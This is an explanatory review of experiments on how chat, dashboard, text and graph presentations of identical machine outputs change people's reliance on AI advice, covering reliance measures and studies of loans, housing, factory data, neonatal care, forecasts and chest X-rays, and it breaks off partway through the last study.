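# How conversational presentation changes reliance on identical machine outputs

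## What is being compared, and how is reliance measured?

Computer systems can present the same advice in different forms. For example, a bank's model might use a loan applicant's income, credit history and requested amount to class the applicant as not credit worthy. One loan officer sees the result in a table row with an application number, the label "not credit worthy" and a probability. Another types a question into a chat window and gets a two-sentence reply that describes the applicant as a poor risk and mentions the missing credit history. The model's output is the same for both officers, but they may differ in how readily they accept it, how much of the file they read first, and whether they notice when the model is wrong.

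The question belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and to the newer field of human-computer interaction. Early work dealt with automation in settings such as aviation. From about 2020, many experiments studied classifiers, programs that pick one label from a short list. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more and more advice has come from large language models, which generate running text. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) turned the loan case into an experiment that compared a chat with a dashboard, a screen of charts, tables and controls that stays in view. Researchers making such a comparison must decide what counts as the same output and how to measure what people do with it.

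### What "the same output" can mean

The strictest comparison keeps the words identical and changes only how they are presented. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave participants identical answers to general-knowledge questions as a screen recording of ChatGPT typing, a video of the voice assistant Alexa speaking, or a Wikipedia page. Any difference in ratings in such a study must come from the presentation, which includes the source's name, the motion of the typing, the voice and the layout, rather than from the content or phrasing. In their second experiment, Anderl and colleagues also showed some participants versions without brand names, which separates the effect of a familiar name from that of the format.

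Even when the wording is identical, the presentations can differ in more than how conversational they are. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, presented the same four health texts to 405 people as an article, a chatbot reply or a forum post. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, the forum post had voting controls and a username that hinted at medical expertise, and the chatbot reply had no picture. A difference between these conditions therefore reflects the whole format as people meet it online, and the conversational form is only one possible cause. Fixing the wording also makes the comparison less realistic, because a chatbot that recites an encyclopedia entry doesn't sound much like a chatbot.

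A looser comparison keeps the facts and changes the words or graphics. The loan model's probability of repayment might appear as 0.31 in a table cell and as "unlikely to repay" in a sentence. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024) reports a set of experiments of this kind, in which participants learned about a restaurant through a conversation or a more standard tabular listing, then judged how likely they were to dine there. A same-facts study can show a designer which version serves readers better, but it cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the rewriting, because order, emphasis, length and precision usually change along with the form. It is also worth checking that both versions give the same facts, since a reader cannot recover 0.31 from "unlikely".

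The loosest comparison keeps the underlying model and changes the interface, as He and colleagues did with their dashboard and chat. What people see then depends on what they click or ask, so two users of the same model may read different explanations, and one may never ask the question that would have exposed an error. Such a study can show what happens when an organisation replaces one product with another, but little about why. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared systems that differed even more. Their 134 industrial decision-makers worked on manufacturing tasks with either a dashboard or a chatbot, and only the chatbot used AI.

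A claim that form alone changes behaviour needs evidence from studies that keep the wording the same. For a bank deciding whether to replace its dashboard with a conversational interface, a study that keeps only the underlying model the same is more useful, even though it mixes form with other differences, because the bank's officers will encounter all of those differences together.

### Reliance, trust and their failures

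Reliance means acting on a machine's output. An observer can record this behaviour, such as a loan officer granting or refusing a loan. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on advice.

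People can follow advice from a source they distrust, or reject advice from one they trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice for lack of a better option, and another who trusts the adviser in general but rejects one particular tip. Data support this distinction between trust and reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Anderl and colleagues' participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy in general than conversational agents, yet they had found specific answers more credible when an agent delivered them. A questionnaire about trust in a source can therefore wrongly predict whether people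 will believe its answers.

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. The older literature on automation calls these "misuse" and "disuse", terms Parasuraman and Riley discussed in their review of how operators use automated systems. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A fixed policy can achieve only one of these. For example, an officer who always follows the model will never under-rely but will adopt all of its errors.

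Some of these failures stem from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experimental work on automation bias and on complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of a machine. It links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the loan model gives no warning about an implausible income figure and the officer overlooks it too. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it, as when the officer approves a loan the model recommends despite a record of defaults in the file.

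Some studies collect credibility ratings instead of asking for a decision. The useful measure in these studies is discernment, the gap between people's credibility ratings for accurate and inaccurate information. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's study, readers of the article version gave true texts an average of 3.17 on a five-point scale and false texts 2.17, so their discernment was about one point. A format that raised both averages equally would make people more believing without changing their discernment. Discernment is closer to reliance than general trust is because it concerns particular pieces of information, but it is still a judgement rather than an action.

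### Answer, advice, answer again

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often a person's decision matches the AI's. This is misleading because people often reach the same answer on their own. If an officer would have refused an applicant anyway, the match doesn't show that the advice influenced the decision. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason to separate the cases, which is that a wrong decision an AI talked someone into differs from one the person would have made unaided.

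Their remedy comes from research on human advice, where a "judge" decides and an "advisor" advises. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, then answers again. In their own experiment, 200 people read hotel reviews and classed each as genuine or fake, saw a classifier's verdict, and could then revise their answer. The classifier, a support vector machine (a pre-chatbot technique), was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, because otherwise participants would have had few errors to catch.

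When a study records a person's answer before and after they see the AI's advice, every initial disagreement has one of four outcomes. A person who was wrong either switches to the AI's right answer or keeps their own, and a person who was right either rejects the AI's wrong advice or accepts it. Cases where the first answer already matched the advice are excluded because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states, nobody can infer reliance from them.

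Having participants decide in two or more steps has become standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used this design. The studies agreed less on what to compute from the answers. Ten counted how often participants accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues in looking at changes of mind, and two tracked whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

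### The measures, with a worked example

Studies of reliance commonly use four ratios. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues split these disagreements by who was initially right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

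Suppose an officer judges 20 applications, each a yes or a no. The AI is right on 14. The officer alone is right on 13, made up of 9 of the 14 cases the AI gets right and 4 of the 6 it gets wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the officer and the AI initially agree on 11 cases, 9 where both are right and 2 where both are wrong. They disagree on the other 9, where the AI is right on 5 and the officer on 4. Assume the officer does not change the 11 agreed answers.

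Under presentation A the officer switches in 4 of the 5 cases where only the AI was right, and keeps the original answer in 1 of the 4 where only the officer was right. Under presentation B the counts are 3 of 5 and 2 of 4.

| Measure | Formula | Presentation A | Presentation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI ÷ all cases | (11 + 4 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.90 | (11 + 3 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
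| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 | 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56 |
| RAIR | switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| RSR | own right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Accuracy | right final answers ÷ all cases | (9 + 4 + 1) ÷ 20 = 70% | (9 + 3 + 2) ÷ 20 = 70% |

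Accuracy is the same under A and B, so a study that reported only accuracy would find no effect of presentation. Yet the officer relies on the AI more under A, gaining one more right answer from it than under B and losing one more right answer of their own. An officer who copied the AI on all 20 cases would also score 70%, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. The tie also depends on the mix of cases. With 8 cases instead of 4 where only the officer was right, the same ratios would yield 6 right answers from the disagreements under A and 7 under B.

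The agreement fraction picks up the difference, but it overstates the influence of the advice, because it would be 0.55 even if the officer had never seen the advice. It also doesn't show whether the extra agreement under A was wise, which requires comparing switches towards right advice with switches towards wrong advice. Under A, the officer switches towards right advice 80% of the time and towards wrong advice 75% of the time; under B, the rates are 60% and 50%. Presentation A therefore makes the officer more willing to switch and slightly worse at choosing when to do so. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build the framework in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* on this separation, defining reliance as the probability of following the AI and treating difficulty in telling good signals from bad as a different source of loss.

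Published results show the same pattern. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples were associated with a higher RAIR than explanations that listed influential features, and with a lower RSR than no explanation, meaning that people followed more good advice but also more bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), so the higher score does not show that they detected errors better.

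"Over-reliance" can be measured in several ways, which can give different results for the same decisions. Under presentation A, the officer ended up with 5 of the AI's 6 wrong answers (83%), gave in on 3 of the 4 cases where the officer had been right (75%), and made 3 harmful switches in 9 disagreements (33%). Raees and Papangelis give the formula for the last measure. Figliè and colleagues list three tests for excessive reliance. By the first, people rely too much if they accept advice more often than the system is right, which happens under both presentations (90% and 80% acceptance against 70% accuracy). The other two compare acceptance of wrong advice with acceptance of right advice, either across all cases or only where the person and the AI first disagreed. By these tests, reliance is not excessive under either presentation.

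Schemmer and colleagues set a harder standard, under which reliance is fully appropriate only if the person and AI together outperform each of them alone. The officer alone scores 65% and the AI alone scores 70%. Neither presentation meets the standard, because neither raises their joint score above 70%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a milder test from earlier studies, in which the pair only has to outperform the person. Both presentations pass that test, but it doesn't reveal the AI errors that the officer adopted.

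### What the two-step design misses

The design captures errors of commission well because each case comes with an explicit recommendation that the person can follow or refuse. It is poorly suited to errors of omission, since a participant who has studied an application to answer it has already done the search they might have skipped if a system had flagged nothing.

Having participants answer before they see the output may also change how much they rely on it. Designers use such steps, called cognitive forcing functions, to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept an output. People who open a chatbot usually ask before forming a view, so two-step experiments may understate how much they rely on a chat in ordinary use. The comparison between two presentations is still fair as long as participants answer first under both.

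These measures are also hard to apply to chat. Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all of them come from classification tasks with a fixed right answer, where people accept or reject the machine's output whole. A chatbot's reply may contain several paragraphs, some right and some wrong, and the user may adopt only part of it. Most studies in their review also used lay participants or crowd workers, and most measured single encounters, so they don't show how reliance develops as someone gets to know a system.

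When a system makes no discrete recommendation to accept, researchers use substitutes for acceptance rates. Figliè and colleagues' dashboard made no recommendations, so they measured intended reliance, meaning how willing people said they were to use the system for later decisions. Self-reports tracked behaviour only loosely in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so such stated intentions are weak evidence of what the same people would do when shown a wrong answer.

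## Do people check less when a chat replaces a dashboard?

Three experiments published between 2022 and 2026 compared a chat with a dashboard or a web form. In a housing search, chat users were less likely to look beyond the machine's recommendation. In a loan task, people who talked to a language model abandoned more of their own correct answers than dashboard users did, although they spent nearly twice as long on the study. Factory managers found a chatbot less demanding than a dashboard, but the researchers did not record how the managers dealt with wrong answers. All three experiments kept the data or model the same, but they changed other features besides the conversational form.

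### A housing search by chat or by web form

Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *To Trust or Not To Trust*, recruited 240 people online to find housing for imaginary students in Delft. Each participant used the same interface for two searches, with requirements such as a maximum rent or a nearby supermarket. The easy search had three requirements and the hard one had five. For each search, only one house in the database met them all.

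Half the participants entered the requirements in a web form. The other half gave them to a chatbot, either by typing freely or by pressing suggested replies. The chatbot was of a kind common before ChatGPT, which recognises a limited set of requests and extracts the details it needs from each message. A recommender then proposed one house, and the participant could submit it or open the full list and look for a better match. The recommender worked correctly for half of each group and always proposed a random wrong house to the rest.

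Both interfaces had the same houses, recommender and available actions, but people entered their requirements differently. The form showed all the preferences to fill in, while chat users had to bring them up in conversation. Even the accurate recommender could go wrong if someone left a requirement out. Gupta and colleagues analysed 456 submissions from 228 people after removing incomplete and repeated work.

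| | Chat, accurate system | Web form, accurate system | Chat, inaccurate system | Web form, inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions in which the person opened the full list | 38% | 72% | 65% | 86% |
| Correct submissions | 65% | 63% | 42% | 53% |
| Average time per search (minutes) | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Average trust score (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

With the inaccurate system, people could only find the right house by opening the full list. Chat users opened it in 65% of submissions and web users in 86%. In the rest, people accepted a wrong recommendation without looking at any alternative. Overall, 42% of chat submissions and 53% of web submissions were correct. Chat users scored lower because they opened the list less often. When people did open it, the two groups did about equally well, with 65% of chat submissions and 62% of web submissions correct.

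These figures on behaviour are only descriptive, because Gupta and colleagues call the chat users' shorter completion times significant but report no test of time, checking or correctness. I made a rough calculation from the published percentages, cautiously counting each person's two submissions as one observation. The gap in checking is 21 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, and the gap in correct submissions is 11 points, with a standard error of about 9. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in checking, but it could explain the gap in correct submissions.

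With the inaccurate system, trust averaged 3.45 out of 5 among chat users and 2.37 among web users, a significant difference. The trust score comes from a 26-question survey about recommender systems, and several of its categories, including ease of use and recommendation quality, also counted toward a separate satisfaction score. Some of the gap may therefore exist because people enjoyed using the chat more, not because they believed it more.

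Chat users trusted the inaccurate system significantly less than the accurate one, while web users' trust was about the same for both. Checking was also more common when the system was inaccurate, by 27 points among chat users and 14 points among web users. But chat users who were shown only wrong houses still trusted the system more, and checked it less, than web users who were shown right ones.

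When the recommender was accurate, chat users opened the list about half as often as web users, finished about a minute sooner and were right about as often. Checking less was harmful only when the recommendation was wrong, and the screen did not show participants whether they had the accurate version of the recommender.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard and three kinds of chat

He et al. recruited 306 people online to judge ten loan applications each, before and after seeing the AI's advice. The advice came from a conventional classifier, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right on seven and wrong on three. In a pilot, 20 people without advice scored about 60%.

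There were five groups of 61 or 62 people. One saw the AI's verdict and nothing else. Another also had a dashboard with five types of explanation behind tabs, including the features that weighed most in the verdict and the smallest change to the application that would reverse it. The other three groups reached the same five types of explanation through a chat:

- In the scripted chat, participants clicked on ready-made questions and chose values from menus.
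- The evaluative chat added feedback on the participant's own reasoning. It steered people towards the three features they had named as most important in their first decision, and showed how those features figured in the AI's explanation.
- In the language-model chat, participants could type any question. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, chose a suitable explanation method and put the result into its own words.

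The scripted chat comes closest to changing only the form of presentation. The language-model chat also changed the wording, and its users looked at a different mix of explanations. On average, they each opened the explanation of a single feature's general effect on creditworthiness 3.6 times, compared with 13.5 times in the scripted chat, but they used several other explanations more.

| Group | Agreement fraction | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Share of the AI's errors accepted |
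|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 70% |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 85% |
| Scripted chat | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Evaluative chat | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 85% |
| Language-model chat | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 93% |

The last column does not appear in the paper, but it can be calculated from the agreement and accuracy figures because each decision had only two options and the AI was wrong on exactly three cases. Rounding makes it uncertain by up to two percentage points. Unlike RSR, it includes errors participants made before they saw the advice.

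All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI more often than the verdict-only group and kept fewer of their own right answers. The scripted chat and dashboard groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. With about 60 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but its results give a bank no reason to expect a menu-driven chat to change its officers' reliance much in either direction.

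Users of the language-model chat did have a significantly lower RSR than dashboard users, 0.11 against 0.29, and no higher RAIR, so they gave up more of their own right answers without taking up more of the AI's. The difference looks smaller across all the errors people ended up with. Dashboard users already accepted 85% of the AI's mistakes, and language-model users accepted 93%. Adding a dashboard to a bare verdict had a larger effect, raising the share from 70% to 85%.

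The result for the language-model chat is provisional for several reasons. Each person's RSR depends on at most three cases. The difference between the language-model chat and the scripted chat (0.11 against 0.23) was not significant, so the data do not show that the language model itself mattered. He and colleagues also added the language-model group in a follow-up, after they had preregistered the study (publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned groups before collecting data). The original experiment, which had 245 participants, four groups and no language model, appears in Aishwarya's 2023 master's thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*.

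He et al. designed the evaluative chat to prevent over-reliance, expecting that people who saw their own reasons beside the AI's would think more critically about its advice. They found no significant difference between the evaluative and scripted chats in trust or appropriate reliance, and RSR was nearly the same (0.26 against 0.23).

### How the loan study's abstract compares with its tests

In their abstract, He and colleagues report that a conversational interface can help people understand the AI better, and trust it more, than a dashboard does. Their hypothesis tests provide little support for this claim. They found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and either of the two menu-driven chats, and they rejected the hypothesis.

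People with the dashboard or a menu-driven chat scored higher than the verdict-only group on one of three trust scales, which asks how understandable and predictable the system seems. The chat groups did not score significantly higher than the dashboard group. He and colleagues took the chats' slightly higher averages as partial support for their hypothesis, while Aishwarya, with the same four groups, concluded that the data did not support it. The prediction that chat would make reliance more appropriate also failed. The abstract's other main claim, that the language-model chat increased over-reliance, is based on a significant difference, but that difference comes from the group He and colleagues added later.

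### More time, but not more caution

The evidence is mixed on whether people over-rely on chat because it makes them hurry. The housing study fits this explanation, since chat users there were quicker and checked less. The loan study does not fit it, because the language-model group kept the fewest of its own right answers despite being significantly slower than every other group. That group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 52 for the scripted chat, 45 for the evaluative chat, 34 for the dashboard and 22 for the verdict alone.

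Participants probably spent some of that hour waiting, because the system called GPT-4 about 13 times for each loan application. Those given explanations also had to view at least two per application. They weren't necessarily checking the verdict while they read these, because the explanations came from the same system as the verdict. The independent evidence was in the applicant's file, and the recorded times don't show how long participants spent on it.

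The extra time did not bring better understanding either. With each decision, participants named the three features that had influenced them most, and He and colleagues compared these with the AI's ranking. The language-model group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the dashboard group or either menu-driven chat group. Participants who said the explanations had helped them understand the features agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.25) and had a lower RSR (−0.29). He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do, but their experiment did not test this directly.

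### A drone study with matching figures

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. In the study, 57 participants with some experience of AI judged 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system was right on 14 of them. Participants saw its verdict alone, with a dashboard, or with a chat based on the language model Llama 3.1. RSR was lowest with the chat.

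This should not count as a replication of the loan study, although it looks like one. The agreement fraction, switch fraction, RAIR and RSR in the three groups match those in He and colleagues' verdict-only, dashboard and language-model groups to two decimal places, as do the standard deviations. All five test statistics are also identical, from 33.66 for agreement to 9.09 for accuracy. Only the average accuracy differs, at 0.74 instead of 0.65 for the dashboard and 0.71 instead of 0.63 for the chat.

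The match in the test statistics is notable because these numbers depend on which groups are tested and how many people are in them. The statistics in the paper by He and colleagues were calculated from five groups and 306 people, while Nguyen and colleagues report theirs for three groups and 57 people. Aishwarya's thesis, for example, gives the same group averages for agreement as the later paper, but without the language-model group the test statistic is 28.45 rather than 33.66. The figures alone do not explain why the two studies match, and until that is explained, the drone study adds no independent evidence about chat and reliance.

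### Factory managers with a chatbot or a dashboard

The most recent of the three comparisons, by Figliè and colleagues, ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Its 134 participants were managers in manufacturing and related industries, closer to the intended users than the general online samples in the housing and loan studies. Each used either a dashboard or a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

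Both interfaces gave access to the same year of simulated factory data, and the tasks and scoring were the same. But the chatbot could interpret a question, retrieve the figures and put together an answer, while dashboard users had to find and combine the figures themselves. Any difference may therefore come from the AI's assistance as much as from the conversational form.

Participants completed three tasks of increasing complexity. First, they had to find the day in May when the factory used the most energy. Then they chose the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, along with a second choice. Finally, they used more than a dozen indicators to assign three specialist crews to three machines, each from a different family.

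| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot (seconds) | Time, dashboard (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-consumption day | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Power-down feature | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Three crews | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

Chatbot users were reliably faster only on the first task. They were slower on average on the other two, though chance could explain those differences. Overall accuracy was 76% with the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard, not a significant difference. The chatbot's accuracy advantage fell significantly from the easiest task to the hardest, where dashboard users were slightly more accurate. Figliè and colleagues relate this to cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when the form of the information suits the task.

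Chatbot users also reported a lower mental workload on a standard questionnaire, though the difference was less than half as large on the hardest task as on the easiest. Even on the crew task, where typical scores were only about half the maximum, managers with the chatbot found the work less demanding. This could be a concern if people take ease as a sign that an answer is sound, but the experiment cannot show whether they did.

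All participants did the tasks in the same order, so the effects of complexity are hard to separate from those of practice and fatigue. For the two harder tasks, "accuracy" means agreement with a formula the researchers devised, and other answers may have been reasonable. Chatbot users may also have been faster partly because some of them copied the task wording into the chat. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted in some or all of the wording of at least one task, and they finished about a minute faster on average than the others.

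Figliè and colleagues measured reliance only by asking managers what they would be willing to do. After each task, the managers rated how likely they were to act on the information from their interface alone, after a colleague's second opinion, and after verifying it with another analytical tool. Chatbot and dashboard users did not differ reliably on the first two ratings, but chatbot users were more willing to act after verifying the information with another tool.

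The researchers suggest that outside verification may matter more for a chatbot than for a dashboard. That is plausible, since chatbot users may have seen only an answer, without the data that dashboard users see before reaching their conclusion. But the result comes from one of three newly written questions, and the managers might not have carried out the check they said would reassure them.

### The missing test

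One smaller comparison helps explain why people might like a chat and still want something to check it against. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants, mostly from computer science, used both a chatbot and a dashboard. The chatbot gave them more direct access to information, but they valued the dashboard for getting an overview and verifying information.

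In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people without AI expertise first saw static explanations of an AI system. One group then discussed the explanations with a chatbot, while a control group spent more time studying them alone. The chatbot group came to rate the explanations as more useful and easier to use, while the control group's ratings fell, so extra time alone does not explain the improvement. Like the trust scores in the housing study, these ratings do not measure how well people would spot a wrong explanation.

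To measure checking properly, researchers would need to plant errors and count the errors people catch under each interface. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared natural-language requests with queries written in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. Participants could read SQL, so they could inspect the query a model had generated before accepting it. The researchers still concluded that their data could not show whether users would notice a query that ran normally but returned the wrong result. They propose planting such queries and recording how often people catch them before accepting the answer. They also propose repeating the comparison with people who cannot read SQL, to find out whether they overestimate their accuracy and whether they find another way to check.

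## Do sentences lead to better decisions than numbers and graphs?

When a chat replaces a dashboard, people get the output as sentences and have to ask for it. Other experiments leave out the conversation and compare sentences with graphs, tables or images of the same data or the same AI advice. Hospital staff and players of a weather game tended to make better decisions with text that described the data accurately. But when an AI gave wrong advice about chest X-rays, clinicians caught fewer of its errors with a written explanation than with a visual one.

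### Matching the format to the task

Early experiments on graphs and tables gave conflicting results. In 1991 Iris Vessey argued that neither format is better in general and that performance depends on how well the format suits the task. Figliè and colleagues used this theory, called cognitive fit, to interpret their factory results. TheorizeIt's reference page *Cognitive fit theory* quotes Vessey's explanation that people whose format matches the task don't need to "transform the mental representation" before they can solve the problem. A mismatched format requires this extra step, which takes effort and leaves room for mistakes.

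Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the theory with a year of bank deposits and withdrawals, which participants saw as either a graph or a table, as a redrawn example in *Decision making with visualizations* shows. An invented account with six months of data illustrates the idea:

| | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 410 | 395 | 420 | 405 | 415 | 400 |
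| Withdrawals | 310 | 335 | 360 | 390 | 425 | 455 |

A reader can get April's withdrawals, 390, directly from the table but would have to estimate them from a graph. The graph makes it easier to see whether withdrawals are catching up with deposits, because the two lines draw together and cross between April and May. A sentence is enough for the gist, such as "Withdrawals have risen every month and have exceeded deposits since May."

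Vessey's theory dealt with graphs and tables, so applying it to the sentence extends it. The sentence saves the reader from comparing twelve numbers, because the writer has already compared them. But a reader who has only the sentence cannot recover April's figure, and would not notice if the writer had mistakenly written "April" instead of "May".

Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving managers the formats they want would do little to help them solve problems faster or better, and that designers should base the format on the task instead.

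### Newborns' vital signs as text or graphs

Monitors in neonatal intensive care plot a baby's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and temperature as line graphs. In 2005 Law and colleagues showed 40 doctors and nurses recordings from real patients, half as graphs and half as written summaries, and asked them to choose from 18 possible actions. The staff chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and took no longer, yet most said they preferred the graphs.

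van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, repeated the experiment with 35 staff at an Edinburgh hospital and added summaries written by a computer program, BT-45. Each participant judged 24 cases, eight in each format. Their score for a case was the share of appropriate actions they selected minus the share of inappropriate ones. For example, someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35.

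Scores averaged 0.39 with the human-written summaries, 0.34 with the computer-generated ones and 0.33 with the graphs. The gap between the human-written summaries and the graphs is about half a standard deviation. The difference across all three formats narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060), but the difference between the human-written summaries and the graphs was significant. Participants took about the same time with every format.

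All three versions came from the same recordings, but the summaries were edited. A consultant and two experienced nurses wrote the human ones, describing only obvious changes and leaving out artefacts, such as a reading that drops to zero when a probe falls off. They avoided clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the texts for it. However, the same three clinicians decided which actions counted as appropriate, so their view of what mattered in each case may have shaped both their summaries and the answer key. That would give the human text an advantage.

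BT-45 also removed artefacts and put the data into sentences, but its summaries did no better than the graphs, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the text is written. The human summaries were longer and more coherent, and more often grouped related measurements, while some participants found the computer's descriptions awkward or inconsistent. Still, staff did as well with the computer's text as with a display they used every day. Current language models write much more fluently than BT-45 did, but the experiment cannot show whether fluent text would be enough without an expert choosing what to include.

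### Weather forecasts in words

In *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) studied forecasts, which leave the outcome uncertain even when the data are correct. In an online game, 442 adults used forecasts of rain and temperature to decide where and when an ice-cream vendor should work, and stated how confident they were in each choice. Their winnings depended on the choice, their confidence and whether it rained in the simulation, so they could do well by choosing better or by being less confident in bad choices.

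| | Graphs | Text | Graphs and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average winnings, all players | 81 | 101 | 118 |
| Average winnings, women | 61 | 114 | 118 |
| Average confidence, all players | 79% | 66% | 84% |

Players given both text and graphs won about 45% more than players given graphs alone, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Players given only text won 25% more than those given only graphs. The 2016 paper reports no test for that second difference. *Data-to-Text Generation Improves Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the longer version by Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser, reports it as significant but gives no p-value. Nearly all of the benefit came from women, while men won similar amounts with every format.

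The text was less precise than the graphs. For a 30% chance of rain, one version followed World Meteorological Organization guidelines and described rain as "possible - less likely than not". The other copied the style of television forecasts ("Mainly dry with sunny spells") and gave no probability. Players did about equally well with both. Part of the gain may therefore come from simplifying the forecast, which a designer could also do with a simpler graph.

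These players won more with text than with graphs, although they were less confident. *From Delays to Densities* (2024), which compared ways of showing uncertain data, also found that people were less confident with text than with visualizations. It did not find that text led to better decisions, as both formats supported rational choices. Speech led to slightly riskier choices than either, and people trusted it most.

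### Verdicts on online claims

The neonatal summaries and the forecasts described a situation without recommending what to do. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) tested formats for a system that gives a verdict. Its 375 participants each rated the credibility of four online claims from 1 to 100, on a scale divided into four bands from "not credible" to "credible". A control group rated the claims without help from the system. The others saw or heard an assessment of each claim, which gave the probability that it was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of those sources.

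| Format of the assessment | Claims rated correctly |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 34% |
| Charts | 39% |
| Text | 47% |
| Charts and text | 50% |
| Charts and audio | 55% |
| Audio | 56% |

Every format except charts alone was significantly better than no assistance. For claims that were at least somewhat credible, ratings differed from the control group's by 0.55 standard deviations in the text group and 0.68 in the audio group. Robbemond and colleagues also report that text outperformed charts, but the direct test they describe compares audio with charts. The gap between text and charts is 8.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5 even if each person's four ratings are treated as independent, so chance could explain it.

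The text and charts used the same numbers, but the text opened with the verdict (for example, "The system believes this claim to be" credible). The researchers describe the charts as showing only the probability, the articles and the source ratings, so people had to work out the verdict themselves. Because the task was to choose a rating, this is the kind of mismatch that can hurt decisions according to cognitive fit theory.

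A more serious limitation is that the researchers made every assessment correct. Participants could therefore under-rely on the system but not over-rely on it, and anyone who copied its verdicts would have scored 100%. The higher accuracy with text and audio shows that people accepted more good advice, not that they judged the advice better. Participants also agreed with the system more often as they went along, with accuracy rising from 36% on the first claim to 63% on the fourth. Reported trust did not differ significantly between formats.

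### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

Unlike the Delft experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included wrong advice. The participants were 85 medical students and doctors who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images. For every image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

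Participants saw 20 images in each of four formats:

- the AI's suggestion alone
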